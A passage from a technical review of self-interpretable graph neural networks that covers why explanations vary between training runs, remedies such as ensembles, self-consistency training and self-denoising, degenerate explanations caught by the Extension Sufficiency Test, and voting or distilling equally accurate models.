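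Tai and colleagues call the unnecessary edges redundancy and give two reasons why the limit is often too loose. First, graphs in the same dataset can need different numbers of edges. If some need ten and others five, a limit that suits the first group leaves room for five unnecessary edges in each graph of the second. Second, researchers usually choose $\beta$ by validation accuracy, which can be the same for short and long explanations. Tai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that redundancy is difficult to eliminate.

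They also called redundancy the root cause of the inconsistency, which seems too strong as a general claim. The example has only one ring and therefore one shortest explanation. Azzolin and colleagues studied an idealised network that is always right and whose edge scores are all-or-nothing. They proved that, for objectives like those of SMGNN and GSAT, the loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is a smallest subgraph that preserves the label. A graph can have several such subgraphs. If the label is "has at least one edge", each of the 25 edges is a perfect explanation by itself, so two runs that chose at random would agree only 4% of the time, and no size limit could correct this.

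Two runs can also give different explanations while relying on the same evidence. If deleting each run's five extra edges leaves its class probabilities unchanged, both predictions depend on the ring, and the runs have the same decision basis. If a run's probabilities do change, its classifier has learned to use some of the extra edges, and the runs may have different decision bases.

### Ten runs of each design

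The trained networks released with the 2025 study include ten for each design, with different random seeds. Tai and colleagues report results for these networks in the 2026 paper. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in percent, over the ten runs for three designs on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Explanation AUC is how often the scores rank an edge from the annotated chemical groups above one from elsewhere.

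| Design | Accuracy | Average edge score | Explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 93.0 ± 0.8 | 88.7 ± 8.8 | 91.7 ± 6.0 |
| SMGNN | 89.5 ± 1.0 | 20.5 ± 4.8 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
| GSAT | 92.4 ± 1.0 | 44.4 ± 6.1 | 99.0 ± 0.3 |

GAT doesn't limit the size of its explanations and gives most edges a high score. Its accuracy hardly varied between runs, but the standard deviation of its explanation AUC was nearly eight times that of its accuracy. This fits the redundancy account. The results on Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings, fit it less well. Despite its size penalty, SMGNN had an explanation AUC of 84.4 ± 2.7 there, about the same as GAT's 83.5 ± 2.2. Perhaps the penalty was too weak, since SMGNN's average edge score was still 47%.

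Runs with similar AUCs can still select different edges, because they can make the same number of ranking errors on different edges. In a follow-up paper, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations of independently trained networks. According to a third-party summary of that paper, whose AUC figures mostly match the group's own tables, the average distance between explanations from different SMGNN runs was 10.4 on BA-2Motifs (artificial graphs that contain either a house or a five-edge ring), 16.1 on Benzene and 12.7 on Mutagenicity. The SMGNN runs on Mutagenicity therefore had noticeably different explanations despite nearly identical AUCs. For GSAT, the distances on the three datasets were 4.6, 6.9 and 10.1.

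### Averaging the scores of several models

The remedy from 2025 is an explanation ensemble, which averages the edge scores of several independently trained networks. In the ring example, every run gives the five ring edges a score of 1 and selects each of the other 20 edges with a one-in-four chance. A single run has an AUC of 0.875 because five irrelevant edges tie with the ring. Averaged over five runs, the ring edges still score 1, while the others score about 0.25. An irrelevant edge can then tie with the ring only if all five runs selected it, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is about 2%.

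Averaging scores across five runs raised SMGNN's explanation AUC on Benzene from 84.4% to 91.4%. It also roughly halved the distances, to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, 8.6 on Benzene and 6.2 on Mutagenicity. This is close to the reduction expected if the runs made independent errors, since averaging five independent scores shrinks the noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The true reduction may be smaller if the ensembles were drawn from the same ten runs, because two such ensembles would share two or three members on average and so be more alike than ensembles of newly trained networks.

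Averaging edge scores across runs cannot remove an irrelevant edge that every run selects. It can also hide real differences between the networks. Suppose a graph has two rings, and either is enough for the prediction. If half the runs use one ring and half use the other, the average gives each ring a score of 0.5. That score describes the group of networks but may be wrong about each individual network, since none of them used both rings.

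### When a model explains its own explanation

The same network can also score edges inconsistently. This can be tested by feeding the explanatory graph back into the network so that the explainer scores the edges again. The network is self-consistent if the first mask, $M^{(1)}$, matches the second, $M^{(2)}$. Otherwise, some edges selected the first time lose their high scores, or new edges gain high scores.

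Tai and colleagues present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, which they define here as making the same prediction from the explanation as from the full graph, or $f(G_s) = f(G)$. The structure of the network supports only the converse, that self-consistency implies faithfulness. If the second mask equals the first, the classifier receives the same masked graph both times and must make the same prediction. A different mask could also produce that prediction, for example if the second explanation contained the ring and five different extra edges.

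Their training remedy has two stages. First, they train the network as usual. Then they freeze the encoder and fine-tune the explainer and classifier with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SC} = \big|G_s^{(1)} - G_s^{(2)}\big|$$

This term is the total change in the edge scores between the two explanations. On Benzene, the fine-tuning raised explanation AUC from 84.4% to 90.1% for SMGNN and from 90.7% to 92.8% for GSAT. According to the paper's summary, the distance between separate SMGNN runs also fell from 10.4 to 3.5 on BA-2Motifs and from 12.7 to 2.5 on Mutagenicity. These reductions are larger than those from averaging, and fine-tuning needs only one network.

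Making each run agree with itself does not guarantee that separate runs will agree with each other, because each run could consistently select a different irrelevant edge. But Tai and colleagues point out that the scores that change between the two explanations mostly belong to edges the annotations mark as unimportant. If fine-tuning pushes these scores down, it removes the edges on which separate runs differ.

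Without a size limit, the scores can go up instead. After self-consistency training, GAT's average edge score on Mutagenicity rose from 88.7% to 99.99%. The network kept practically every edge, so the second explanation was the same as the first, and restricting the graph to the explanation never changed a prediction. By both criteria the training succeeded completely, but explanation AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a size penalty raised it to 98.3% and lowered the average edge score to 9.6%. (GAT with a size penalty is the same as SMGNN, and the paper's tables give identical results for the two.)

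### Signal-driven and context-driven edges

Some scores change even when the network stays the same. In May 2026, Tai and colleagues traced this change to message passing. The first mask weakens some edges, so nodes receive different messages the second time. This changes the nodes' representations, which the explainer uses to compute its scores.

This would affect every edge near a weakened one, yet important edges mostly keep their scores. Tai and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of edge. Positive-signal edges have properties that the network has learned to treat as important, so they score high wherever they occur. Negative-signal edges have properties that keep their scores low. Context-driven edges have neither kind of property, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

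Suppose the explainer's output before the sigmoid is the sum of a signal and a context term. An important edge has a signal of 4 and a context term of 1, so its score is $\sigma(5) = 0.99$. A context-driven edge has no signal and a context term of 1, so its score is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If masking reduces both context terms to 0, the important edge's score falls to 0.98 and the context-driven edge's score falls to 0.50.

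The strength of the limit should affect how many edges are of each kind. With a loose limit, the network can give irrelevant edges high scores. As the limit tightens, irrelevant edges should lose their positive signals first. If the limit is too tight, even important edges lose their signals, and accuracy falls.

To test this, Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different values of $\beta$. They compared the change in each edge's score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. When $\beta$ was small, the two changes were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones. As $\beta$ grew, the correlation for important edges increased, and at $\beta = 1$ it could exceed the correlation for unimportant edges. Accuracy was between 95% and 97% at the smaller values of $\beta$, about 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% at $\beta = 1$. Accuracy was nearly constant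 at the smaller values, which also supports the 2025 claim that validation accuracy is a poor way to choose $\beta$.

The correlations fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. If the scores of important edges hardly change, there is little variation to correlate, whatever determines those scores. The idea of a signal that does not depend on context also fits BA-2Motifs poorly, because all the dataset's nodes have the same features and the network can recognise a ring only through message passing. Ring edges may keep their scores because neighbouring edges in the ring keep theirs.

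Tai and colleagues support the argument about limits with a mathematical condition. Let $K$ be the total score that the limit allows. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of positive-signal, negative-signal and context-driven edges, and let $\bar m_a$, $\bar m_b$ and $\bar m_c$ be their average scores. The network stays within the limit with probability at least $q$ if

$$a\,\bar m_a + b\,\bar m_b + c\left(\bar m_c + \tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\right) \le K$$

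This condition is too loose to add much. No edge can score above 1, so allowing a score of 1 for every context-driven edge is always enough. At $q = 0.8$ the expression in brackets is already $\bar m_c + 1$, so the formula requires at least as much room as giving every such edge a score of 1.

The authors describe the hypothesis as an explanatory framework, not a causal proof. They infer the three kinds of edge from how scores behave and cannot identify them from the network's weights.

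### Lowering the scores of unstable edges

If unstable scores mostly belong to irrelevant edges, one can improve an explanation without retraining the network. Self-denoising, the method that the May 2026 paper introduces, computes both masks and then lowers each edge's score according to how much it changed:

$$\tilde m_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta s_{ij})\,m_{ij}^{(1)}\big), \qquad \Delta s_{ij} = \big|m_{ij}^{(1)} - m_{ij}^{(2)}\big|$$

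The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.85 the first time and 0.55 the second, while an important edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With $\eta = 0.5$, the irrelevant edge drops to 0.72 and the important one to 0.79, so the important edge now ranks higher. But if the irrelevant edge had scored 0.85 both times, no value of $\eta$ would have moved it below the important one.

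Tai and colleagues found that setting $\eta$ to 0.5 or 1 usually works well. To choose it more carefully, they fine-tune only the classifier for ten epochs on the corrected explanations and pick the value with the best validation accuracy. The fine-tuning matters because the classifier was not trained on graphs with these altered scores.

With a GIN encoder, self-denoising raised explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, for GAT on Benzene. Many gains were below one point because the original AUC was already above 95%. Results with GraphSAGE and GatedGCN encoders were mostly similar, but GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell very slightly.

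Fine-tuning the classifier also improved accuracy, by as much as 8 points, though the large gains on BA-2Motifs partly reflect failed runs. GAT's original accuracy there was 97.1% with a standard deviation of 8.7, which is what nine runs at 100% and one at 71% would give. Fine-tuning raised the average to 100%, so in that case the whole gain would come from repairing one network.

The correction adds 4% to 6% to the computation, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five networks. Self-consistency training often produced a higher AUC than self-denoising, but it requires fine-tuning the explainer. Applying self-denoising to each network before averaging gave better explanations than averaging alone, which suggests that the two methods remove partly different errors.

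Explanation AUC measures plausibility, because it compares the edge scores with edges that people marked or planted. Tai and colleagues defend this choice by noting that earlier work checked the annotations against the evidence these networks use. But a particular run may have used an edge outside the annotations, and lowering that edge's score would then make the explanation more plausible but less accurate about the original prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* found in 2023 that built-in explanations do not guarantee faithfulness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that equally optimal networks can swap their explanations for opposite classes.

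With self-denoising, the share of graphs whose prediction changed when the model received only the explanation fell from 2.1% to 1.1% for SMGNN on Benzene, but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% for GAT on Mutagenicity. Tai and colleagues argue that this measure favours long explanations, and GAT's explanations on Mutagenicity did keep most of the graph before self-denoising. Neither measure compares one run with another, so these experiments do not show directly whether self-denoising makes separate runs select the same edges.

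### From whole graphs to single nodes

In all these experiments, the networks classify whole graphs. Self-interpretable networks can also classify nodes, as in the co-author network that *Self-Interpretable Graph Learning with Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* (Deng and Shen, 2024) uses as an illustration. No study seems to have repeated the ten-run comparison for node classification.

The argument about loose limits also applies to Cora. If the explanation for a paper may contain more citations than the prediction needs, accuracy does not determine which extra citations are selected. The mechanism behind self-inconsistency applies too, because weakening a citation changes the messages that reach nearby papers.

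Tightening the limit may have the opposite effect on a citation network, however. Suppose a paper cites eight others on its own topic and any two of these citations are enough to classify it. If the limit allows all eight, two runs can select the same eight. If it allows only two, there are 28 equally good explanations, and two runs that choose at random have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.18. Strong homophily makes such cases likely. A short explanation then has to omit some valid citations, and retraining changes which ones it omits.

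Using one mask for the whole graph is also a problem because a citation that is irrelevant to one paper may be essential for classifying another. Using a separate mask for each paper avoids this but requires an explanation and a second pass for every paper.

The methods compared here score only edges, but on some graphs, such as Amazon Computers, a node's own features, which are words, are nearly enough to classify it. A strong penalty on edges could lead a network to drop nearly all of them and rely on the words instead. The explanation would then be nearly empty and would not show the words behind the predictions.

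## When an accurate model's explanation omits the evidence it used

A self-interpretable network's explanation can leave out everything the prediction depends on and show something irrelevant instead, with no loss of accuracy. An explanation with redundant edges, by contrast, still contains the relevant ones. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues called the irrelevant explanations degenerate and proved that several common training objectives allow them.

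### A label in code

The main example uses 5,000 artificial graphs with up to 100 red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. Because both occur in every graph, their presence carries no information about the label.

Here the explainer scores nodes instead of edges. We would expect it to select red and blue nodes. The following network is also right every time:

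- The explainer selects the violet node if blue nodes are in the majority, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier predicts 1 if it receives the violet node and 0 if it receives the green one.

In a graph with 20 red and 30 blue nodes, the explainer can compare the two counts because it processes the whole graph. It selects the violet node, and the classifier predicts 1. The explainer has therefore already classified the graph, and the classifier only converts the selected node into a label. Deleting ten blue nodes would change the prediction, but the explanation contains no blue nodes.

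This requires an explainer that can compute the label and attach it to the right node. Ordinary message passing could not do that here, because a node without edges receives no messages. Azzolin and colleagues used a GNN whose layers also give every node a sum over the whole graph, so the comparison of red and blue is available at every node.

### Why the training loss allows it

The theorem covers SMGNN, GSAT, CAL and two relatives of GSAT. It makes four assumptions:

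- The graph fully determines its label, which we can write as $\phi(G)$.
- Selection is hard, so every node has either the top score of 1 or a fixed low score (0 for SMGNN and CAL, $r$ for GSAT).
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- For each class $y$ there is a separate node $z_y$ that occurs in every graph.

Under these assumptions, an explainer $e$ and a classifier $g$ with

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

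reach the lowest possible expected loss over all graphs from the distribution. More training data would therefore not rule this solution out.

The proof covers each part of the loss in turn. The classification loss is at its minimum because every prediction is right and fully confident. SMGNN adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the share of nodes in the explanation, which is also at its minimum because no permitted explanation is smaller than one node. GSAT's penalty is zero for every unselected node, so selecting a single node again gives the smallest penalty. CAL has no size penalty, and its extra terms also reach their minimum if the part of the network that processes the unselected nodes learns to ignore them.

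SMGNN's loss penalises showing the evidence more than showing the code. In the graph with 20 red and 30 blue nodes, 21 blue nodes are enough to establish a blue majority. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value used for this task, showing them adds 0.4 × 21/52, or 0.16, to the loss, while showing the violet node adds 0.4/52, or 0.008.

GSAT may not need a code, because its unselected nodes keep a score of $r$ instead of 0. They still reach the classifier at a reduced weight, so the classifier could compare the red and blue nodes itself.

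The 2026 theorem is consistent with Azzolin and colleagues' 2025 result that such losses are lowest exactly when every explanation is a smallest subgraph that preserves the label. The 2025 result assumes a classifier that applies the true rule to whatever it receives. Such a classifier would label a violet node alone 0, because it has no blue majority, so the node could not stand for 1. The 2026 theorem drops this assumption, which ordinary training does not enforce.

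Even with the assumption, the smallest explanation can reveal little. A single blue node has a blue majority of one to zero, so it would explain every graph labeled 1. The 2025 paper gives another example with two rules, "the graph has an edge" and "every node has an edge". In any graph that satisfies both rules, a single edge is a smallest explanation for either, so a reader cannot tell from it which rule the model uses.

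A second theorem in the 2026 paper relaxes the requirement that the same nodes occur in every graph. Each class can have its own list of small patterns, as long as the lists do not overlap and every graph contains a pattern from its class's list. If these patterns are no larger than the real evidence, the loss of a code built from them is no higher than the loss of an explanation that shows the evidence. For CAL, the two losses are equal regardless of the size of the patterns or the evidence.

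### Two optimal networks with opposite explanations

Now let the green node stand for 1 and the violet node for 0, and change the classifier to match. Every prediction stays the same, and so does every term of the loss. In general, for any reordering $\pi$ of the classes, the network with

$$e_\pi(G) = z_{\pi(\phi(G))}, \qquad g_\pi(z_y) = \pi^{-1}(y)$$

is also optimal. Two classes allow two codes, and ten classes allow 10!, or about 3.6 million.

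The two colour networks both base their predictions on the numbers of red and blue nodes, but they never select the same node for the same graph. Their explanations therefore have a Jaccard overlap of zero, even though there is no decision-basis multiplicity. If each retrained network learned one of the two codes at random, half of all pairs would agree on every graph and half on none. Agreement would be no more informative than disagreement, because the explanations would omit the evidence in both cases.

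Averaging explanations over many such runs would give the green and violet nodes scores of about 0.5 each and every red and blue node a score of zero. Feeding each explanation back into the network would reveal the omission in only one of the two. With only the violet node as input, there is no blue majority, so the original network switches to green. It also selects green when given only the green node, so that explanation is self-consistent and preserves the prediction.

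### The Extension Sufficiency Test

An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the graph. To test this, Azzolin and colleagues introduced the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $f$ is the complete network and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. $G'$ ranges over every graph that contains $R$ and lies within the original graph. One $G'$ with a different prediction is enough to reject the explanation.

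A large graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so the practical version samples 50 that contain the explanation. It keeps each other node with probability one half, then each remaining edge with the same probability. It rejects the explanation if any sample changes the predicted class or makes the network's prediction highly uncertain.

In the graph with 20 red and 30 blue nodes, a random sample loses its blue majority about 10% of the time. With 50 samples, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%, so EST almost certainly rejects the violet node. With 10 red and 40 blue nodes, the chance per sample is only about one in 80,000, so 50 samples will almost always miss the problem. Azzolin and colleagues tested EST on a GSAT that they had deliberately trained to give misleading explanations for this task. EST rejected 49% of the explanations with 50 samples and about 65% with the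 largest sample counts, while other tests levelled off at around 17%.

Narrower tests make only one kind of change. The table shows what happens in a graph with more red nodes than blue, where the coded explanation is the green node.

| Test | Effect | Verdict on the green node |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | no red or blue nodes remain, so the network still selects green | sufficient |
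| Delete edges elsewhere | the numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same | sufficient |
| Replace the rest with that of another graph from the same class | red nodes still match or outnumber blue ones | sufficient |
| Delete the explanation | the classifier no longer receives the code | necessary |
| EST | some samples have a blue majority, so the network selects violet | not sufficient |

Deleting the explanation is an especially uninformative test here. The classifier depends on the green node, so removing it changes the prediction even though the node has nothing to do with the label. Requiring an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary does not solve the problem either, because the green node passes both the first and fourth tests.

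*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another, so calling an explanation faithful means little without naming the measure.

When EST includes every subgraph, it is guaranteed to accept every prime implicant explanation, meaning one that fixes the prediction whatever else remains in the graph and from which nothing can be dropped. It is also guaranteed to reject explanations that preserve the label by themselves but fail when other parts of the graph are added back. In the graph with 20 red and 30 blue nodes, any 21 blue nodes form a prime implicant explanation, because at most 20 red nodes can accompany them.

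### What ordinary training produces

The theorem proves that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether training does, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour short explanations without reducing accuracy much. Each digit graph represents an image of a handwritten digit, with patches of the image as nodes. All figures are percentages averaged over several seeds.

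| Graphs | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected after keeping only the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
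| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the colour task, one SMGNN run came close to the theoretical example, selecting both the green and the violet node for label 0 and nothing for label 1. An empty explanation is penalised even less than a single node, so the theorem has to exclude it. The test that keeps only the explanation accepted all of this run's label 0 explanations, while EST rejected 99% of them. Across SMGNN runs, the first test's rejection rate had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so its result depended heavily on the seed.

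One GSAT run on the same task usually selected a single red node for label 0 and a single blue node for label 1. These explanations omit nearly all the nodes the network must compare, even though they look reasonable. EST rejected 58.7% of them, while the narrower test rejected under 1%.

On the digits, SMGNN mostly marked patches of background. Its explanation AUC was 43.2%, worse than random scores would achieve. This result does not cleanly fit the theorem's hard selection, because the classifier received every node. SMGNN's scores had collapsed towards zero, so the researchers rescaled each graph's scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted nodes above 0.5 as the explanation. The classifier had used the original small weights, and it may have recognised the digit from the nodes weighted that way. The marked patches still misrepresent the evidence, but the network did not necessarily use them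 as a code.

GSAT selected the digit and some of the background around it, with an explanation AUC of 82.5%. EST rejected only 2.4% of them, so ordinary training can also produce sufficient explanations. SMGNN's results on the sentences are also encouraging, because its explanations were short and contained mostly emotional words that indicate whether a review is positive.

The problem also occurs in DIR, a design whose loss the theorem does not cover. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. When Azzolin and colleagues lowered this share from 60% to 10% on the sentences, accuracy fell by only about two points. In one run at 10%, the explanations for negative reviews consisted of a comma and a full stop, which the researchers had added to every sentence. EST rejected about half of DIR's explanations on this dataset. Earlier research found similar codes in text classifiers that select words as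 their explanation.

### Good explanations that fail and poor ones that pass

EST can reject an explanation that contains all the relevant evidence. Removing half the atoms of a molecule leaves something unlike any molecule in the training data, and the network may change its prediction because the input is unfamiliar. An auditor without access to the model or the data distribution cannot tell whether the prediction changed for this reason or because real evidence was removed. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms to miss fewer misleading explanations.

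Taking the maximum over samples makes false alarms more likely. If each altered graph had a 2% chance of changing the prediction just because it looked unusual, a test with 50 samples would reject 64% of good explanations. The rejection rates on molecules, 64.5% and 75.2%, are therefore weaker evidence of missing information than those on the colour task, where the true rule is known and applies to any subgraph. The molecule explanations tended to highlight single carbon, hydrogen or nitrogen atoms, which carry little information about the label, but Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are hard to judge by eye.

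A separate check used explanations that contained everything relevant, so any rejection was a false alarm. EST rejected about 1% of them on the colour task and 1% to 7% on the digits. The test that swaps in the rest of another graph rejected 35% to 93%, so its high rejection rates elsewhere may partly reflect false alarms.

An explanation can also be too long. If it is the whole graph, the only graph that contains it and lies within the original is the original itself, so the prediction cannot change and EST is zero. GSAT achieved its perfect result on the sentences this way, by giving every word a score close to 1. EST only checks whether anything important is missing and does not penalise irrelevant nodes, so its result needs to appear with the explanation's size.

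### Between loose and tight limits

In 2025, Tai and colleagues attributed irrelevant edges in explanations to weak limits. Azzolin and colleagues found that strong limits can remove the relevant evidence. Both problems can occur in the same network at different settings, and sometimes on different graphs at the same setting.

On the colour task, a sufficient explanation needs only six blue nodes for a graph with 5 red and 45 blue nodes, but 21 for a graph with 20 red and 30 blue. If explanations are limited to ten nodes, the first graph's explanation can include four unnecessary nodes, while the second graph can't have a sufficient explanation. The network can still classify the second graph correctly by using a code.

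Replacing the fixed limit with a size penalty does not help, because any positive penalty penalizes one violet node less than 21 blue ones. A weaker penalty reduces the code's advantage but does not reverse it. With no penalty, the two solutions have the same loss, and so does an explanation that contains the entire graph.

A limit that is too tight or too loose may not affect accuracy. SMGNN classified nearly all the colour graphs correctly, although EST rejected most of its explanations. Accuracy did fall when Tai and colleagues tightened SMGNN's limit on the house and ring graphs of BA-2Motifs, possibly because all nodes in those graphs have the same features, so SMGNN has no distinctive green or violet node to use as a ready-made code.

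Short explanations are safer when the label depends on whether a shape is present. If a graph contains a ring, adding other nodes and edges cannot remove it. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that for such rules, the smallest explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant explanation. When the label depends on a majority instead, each additional red node can require another blue one. Even for shapes, the result assumes that the classifier applies the true rule. If training does not enforce that, a smaller pattern could still act as a code for the label.

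The experiments do not show when a limit becomes too tight. Azzolin and colleagues report EST for only one setting per network and dataset, and their SMGNN on digits had a size penalty 100 times as strong as in their ordinary setup. GSAT used its ordinary settings throughout, yet its rejection rates ranged from zero on the sentences to 64.5% on the molecules. A setting that works for one dataset therefore cannot be relied on to work for another.

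### The same problem in node classification

All these experiments classify whole graphs, but Azzolin and colleagues argue that their findings carry over directly to node classification. For example, if the task is to predict whether each node has more red or more blue neighbours, the explainer can count each colour, compare the totals, and select a green or violet node to signal the answer, as before. They report no experiment that tests this.

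In a citation network such as Cora, every prediction uses the same graph. If the explainer could select papers from anywhere in it, any seven papers could serve as codes for the seven topics. Restricting each explanation to papers within two citations of the one being classified would prevent the same seven from being used for every prediction, since no set of seven is that close to every other paper. The extended theorem suggests that a graph neural network might still use different papers as codes in different parts of the graph.

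## Choosing, combining and reporting equally accurate models

Suppose a bank trains a GNN 20 times on a network of its customers to predict who will repay a loan. The 20 models are about equally accurate but make different predictions for some customers. More stable training settings might reduce these differences, but some would remain. The bank could use the models' majority prediction, train a new model to reproduce the predictions of all 20, refer the disputed cases to its staff, or pick one model for a reason other than accuracy.

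### What retraining reveals about one customer

If 90% of all possible runs predict that a customer will repay and 10% predict default, two independent runs disagree about this customer with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Five runs all agree with probability $0.9^5 + 0.1^5$, or 59%, so five runs are usually too few to detect the instability. With twenty runs, the probability of at least one disagreement is $1 - 0.9^{20} - 0.1^{20}$, or 88%. Raising this to 95% takes 29 runs.

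A majority vote of five runs returns the minority class only if at least three of them choose it. The probability of this is

$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.0086$$

or just under 1%. The table repeats the calculation for customers on whom the runs are more evenly split.

| Share of runs that choose the minority class | Two runs disagree | Five runs all agree | Five-run vote returns the minority class | Two five-run votes disagree |
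|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 59% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 38% | 24% | 10% | 19% |
| 40% | 48% | 9% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 50% | 50% |

Voting almost removes the instability when the split is 90% to 10%, but it hardly helps when the split is close to even.

A stable answer can also be wrong. If the customer with the 90% to 10% split will in fact default, one run in ten gives a correct warning, but fewer than one majority vote in a hundred does. Such shared errors are common. When two of Klabunde and Lemmerich's GATs agreed on the topic of a CiteSeer paper, they were both wrong 27% of the time.

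### Voting and averaging

To set up a vote, the bank trains several models and uses the class that most of them predict. It can instead average their probabilities and choose the class with the highest average. Either way, training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as training and running one.

A vote among an even number of models needs a rule for ties. *Using Graph Convolutional Networks to Address fMRI Small Data Problems* (2025) describes a vote of six networks, each trained on brain data from a different task, on whether a patient will improve with treatment. At least four have to predict improvement, so a tie counts as no improvement. A fraud detector with the same rule would clear every account on which its models were evenly split.

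Méroué and colleagues had groups of five knowledge graph models vote on how to rank possible answers, then compared the groups' rankings. Voting made the top-ten lists more stable for every kind of model, but the lists still differed between groups. Voting also could not stabilise the models' internal representations, which people often reuse for other tasks.

*Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) saves compute by combining predictions from a single training run instead of training several models. It either leaves dropout on and predicts several times or uses several saved checkpoints. These predictions all come from one set of initial weights, so even if they agree, a new run could predict something different.

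### Why averaging adds little accuracy on many graphs

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared single GNNs with averages of five GNNs on eight datasets. Averaging raised accuracy from 71.0% to 71.1% on CiteSeer and from 85.4% to 85.6% on Tolokers2, a network of crowdsourcing workers where the task is to find workers banned by a project. In the classification tasks, averaging raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in image recognition. Averaging ten models did no better than averaging five.

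Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the way message passing smooths predictions. All the runs fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. If each run's predictions also change little from one node to its neighbours, the runs cannot differ much close to a labelled node. For runs that fit the labels exactly, they prove that

$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $V$ is the variance between runs, summed over all nodes. $\rho$ limits how much a run's predictions vary across edges on average, and $E_{\min}$ is the least variation that can fit the labels. $\lambda$ is small when some nodes have only weak connections to labelled ones. With one unlabelled node attached to a labelled node, $\lambda$ is 1. With a chain of ten unlabelled nodes it is about 0.022, so the bound allows about 45 times as much total variance.

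This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 results, in which two GCNs disagreed on 7.3% of CiteSeer papers, because a small change in probability can change the predicted class. Suppose five models estimate the probability that a customer will repay as 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.47. Three predict repayment and two don't, but the average, 0.502, is close to every model's estimate. Averaging can therefore make results more repeatable without making them much more accurate. On CiteSeer, it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between repeats from 0.4 percentage points to less than 0.1.

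Averaging helps more in some tasks than in others. In *Multi-RF Fusion with Multi-GNN Blending for Molecular Property Prediction*, averaging the ten GIN runs on ogbg-molhiv gave an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.780 for the best single run. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, so a bank that ranks accounts for investigation might gain more from averaging than the accuracy figures suggest.

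Vieira and colleagues suggest that choosing the run with the best validation score might keep most of the benefit while requiring only one model to be run. This could be unreliable. In *OmicsGBench* (2026), a benchmark of GNNs on biological data, test scores among the ten configurations with the best validation scores varied more for GNNs than for an MLP. Choosing the best run also doesn't make individual predictions stable, because a bank that repeats the whole procedure will probably choose a different run. Vieira and colleagues also found that averaging the models' weights generally produced a network that did worse than a single model.

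### Distilling several models into one

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of one or more teachers. With several teachers, a common approach is to minimise

$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln q_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the teachers give to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the student's probability. The bank still has to train every teacher, but afterwards it runs only the student. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) names this saving as one common purpose of distillation. Another is to keep the teachers' calibration, meaning the match between their probabilities and how often they are right.

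According to *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026), a student with one teacher inherits that teacher's blind spots, while several teachers can cancel one another's uncorrelated errors. Retrained GNNs share most of their errors, so combining them cancels fewer than combining teachers that use different evidence. *Learning Accurate, Efficient, and Interpretable MLPs on Multiplex Graphs* (2025) trains one teacher GNN for each kind of edge and learns how much weight to give each teacher for each node. A bank could train one teacher on payments and another on shared addresses, and vary how much the student relies on each from customer to customer.

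The student in that method is an MLP, which is fast because it does not need a customer's neighbours at prediction time. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also distils GNNs into MLPs. Distillation raised the MLP's accuracy on Cora, CiteSeer and Amazon Photo, but lowered it where the teacher was weaker than the student. It could therefore lower accuracy on Credit, the graph of bank customers, where the MLP was more accurate than the GNNs in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

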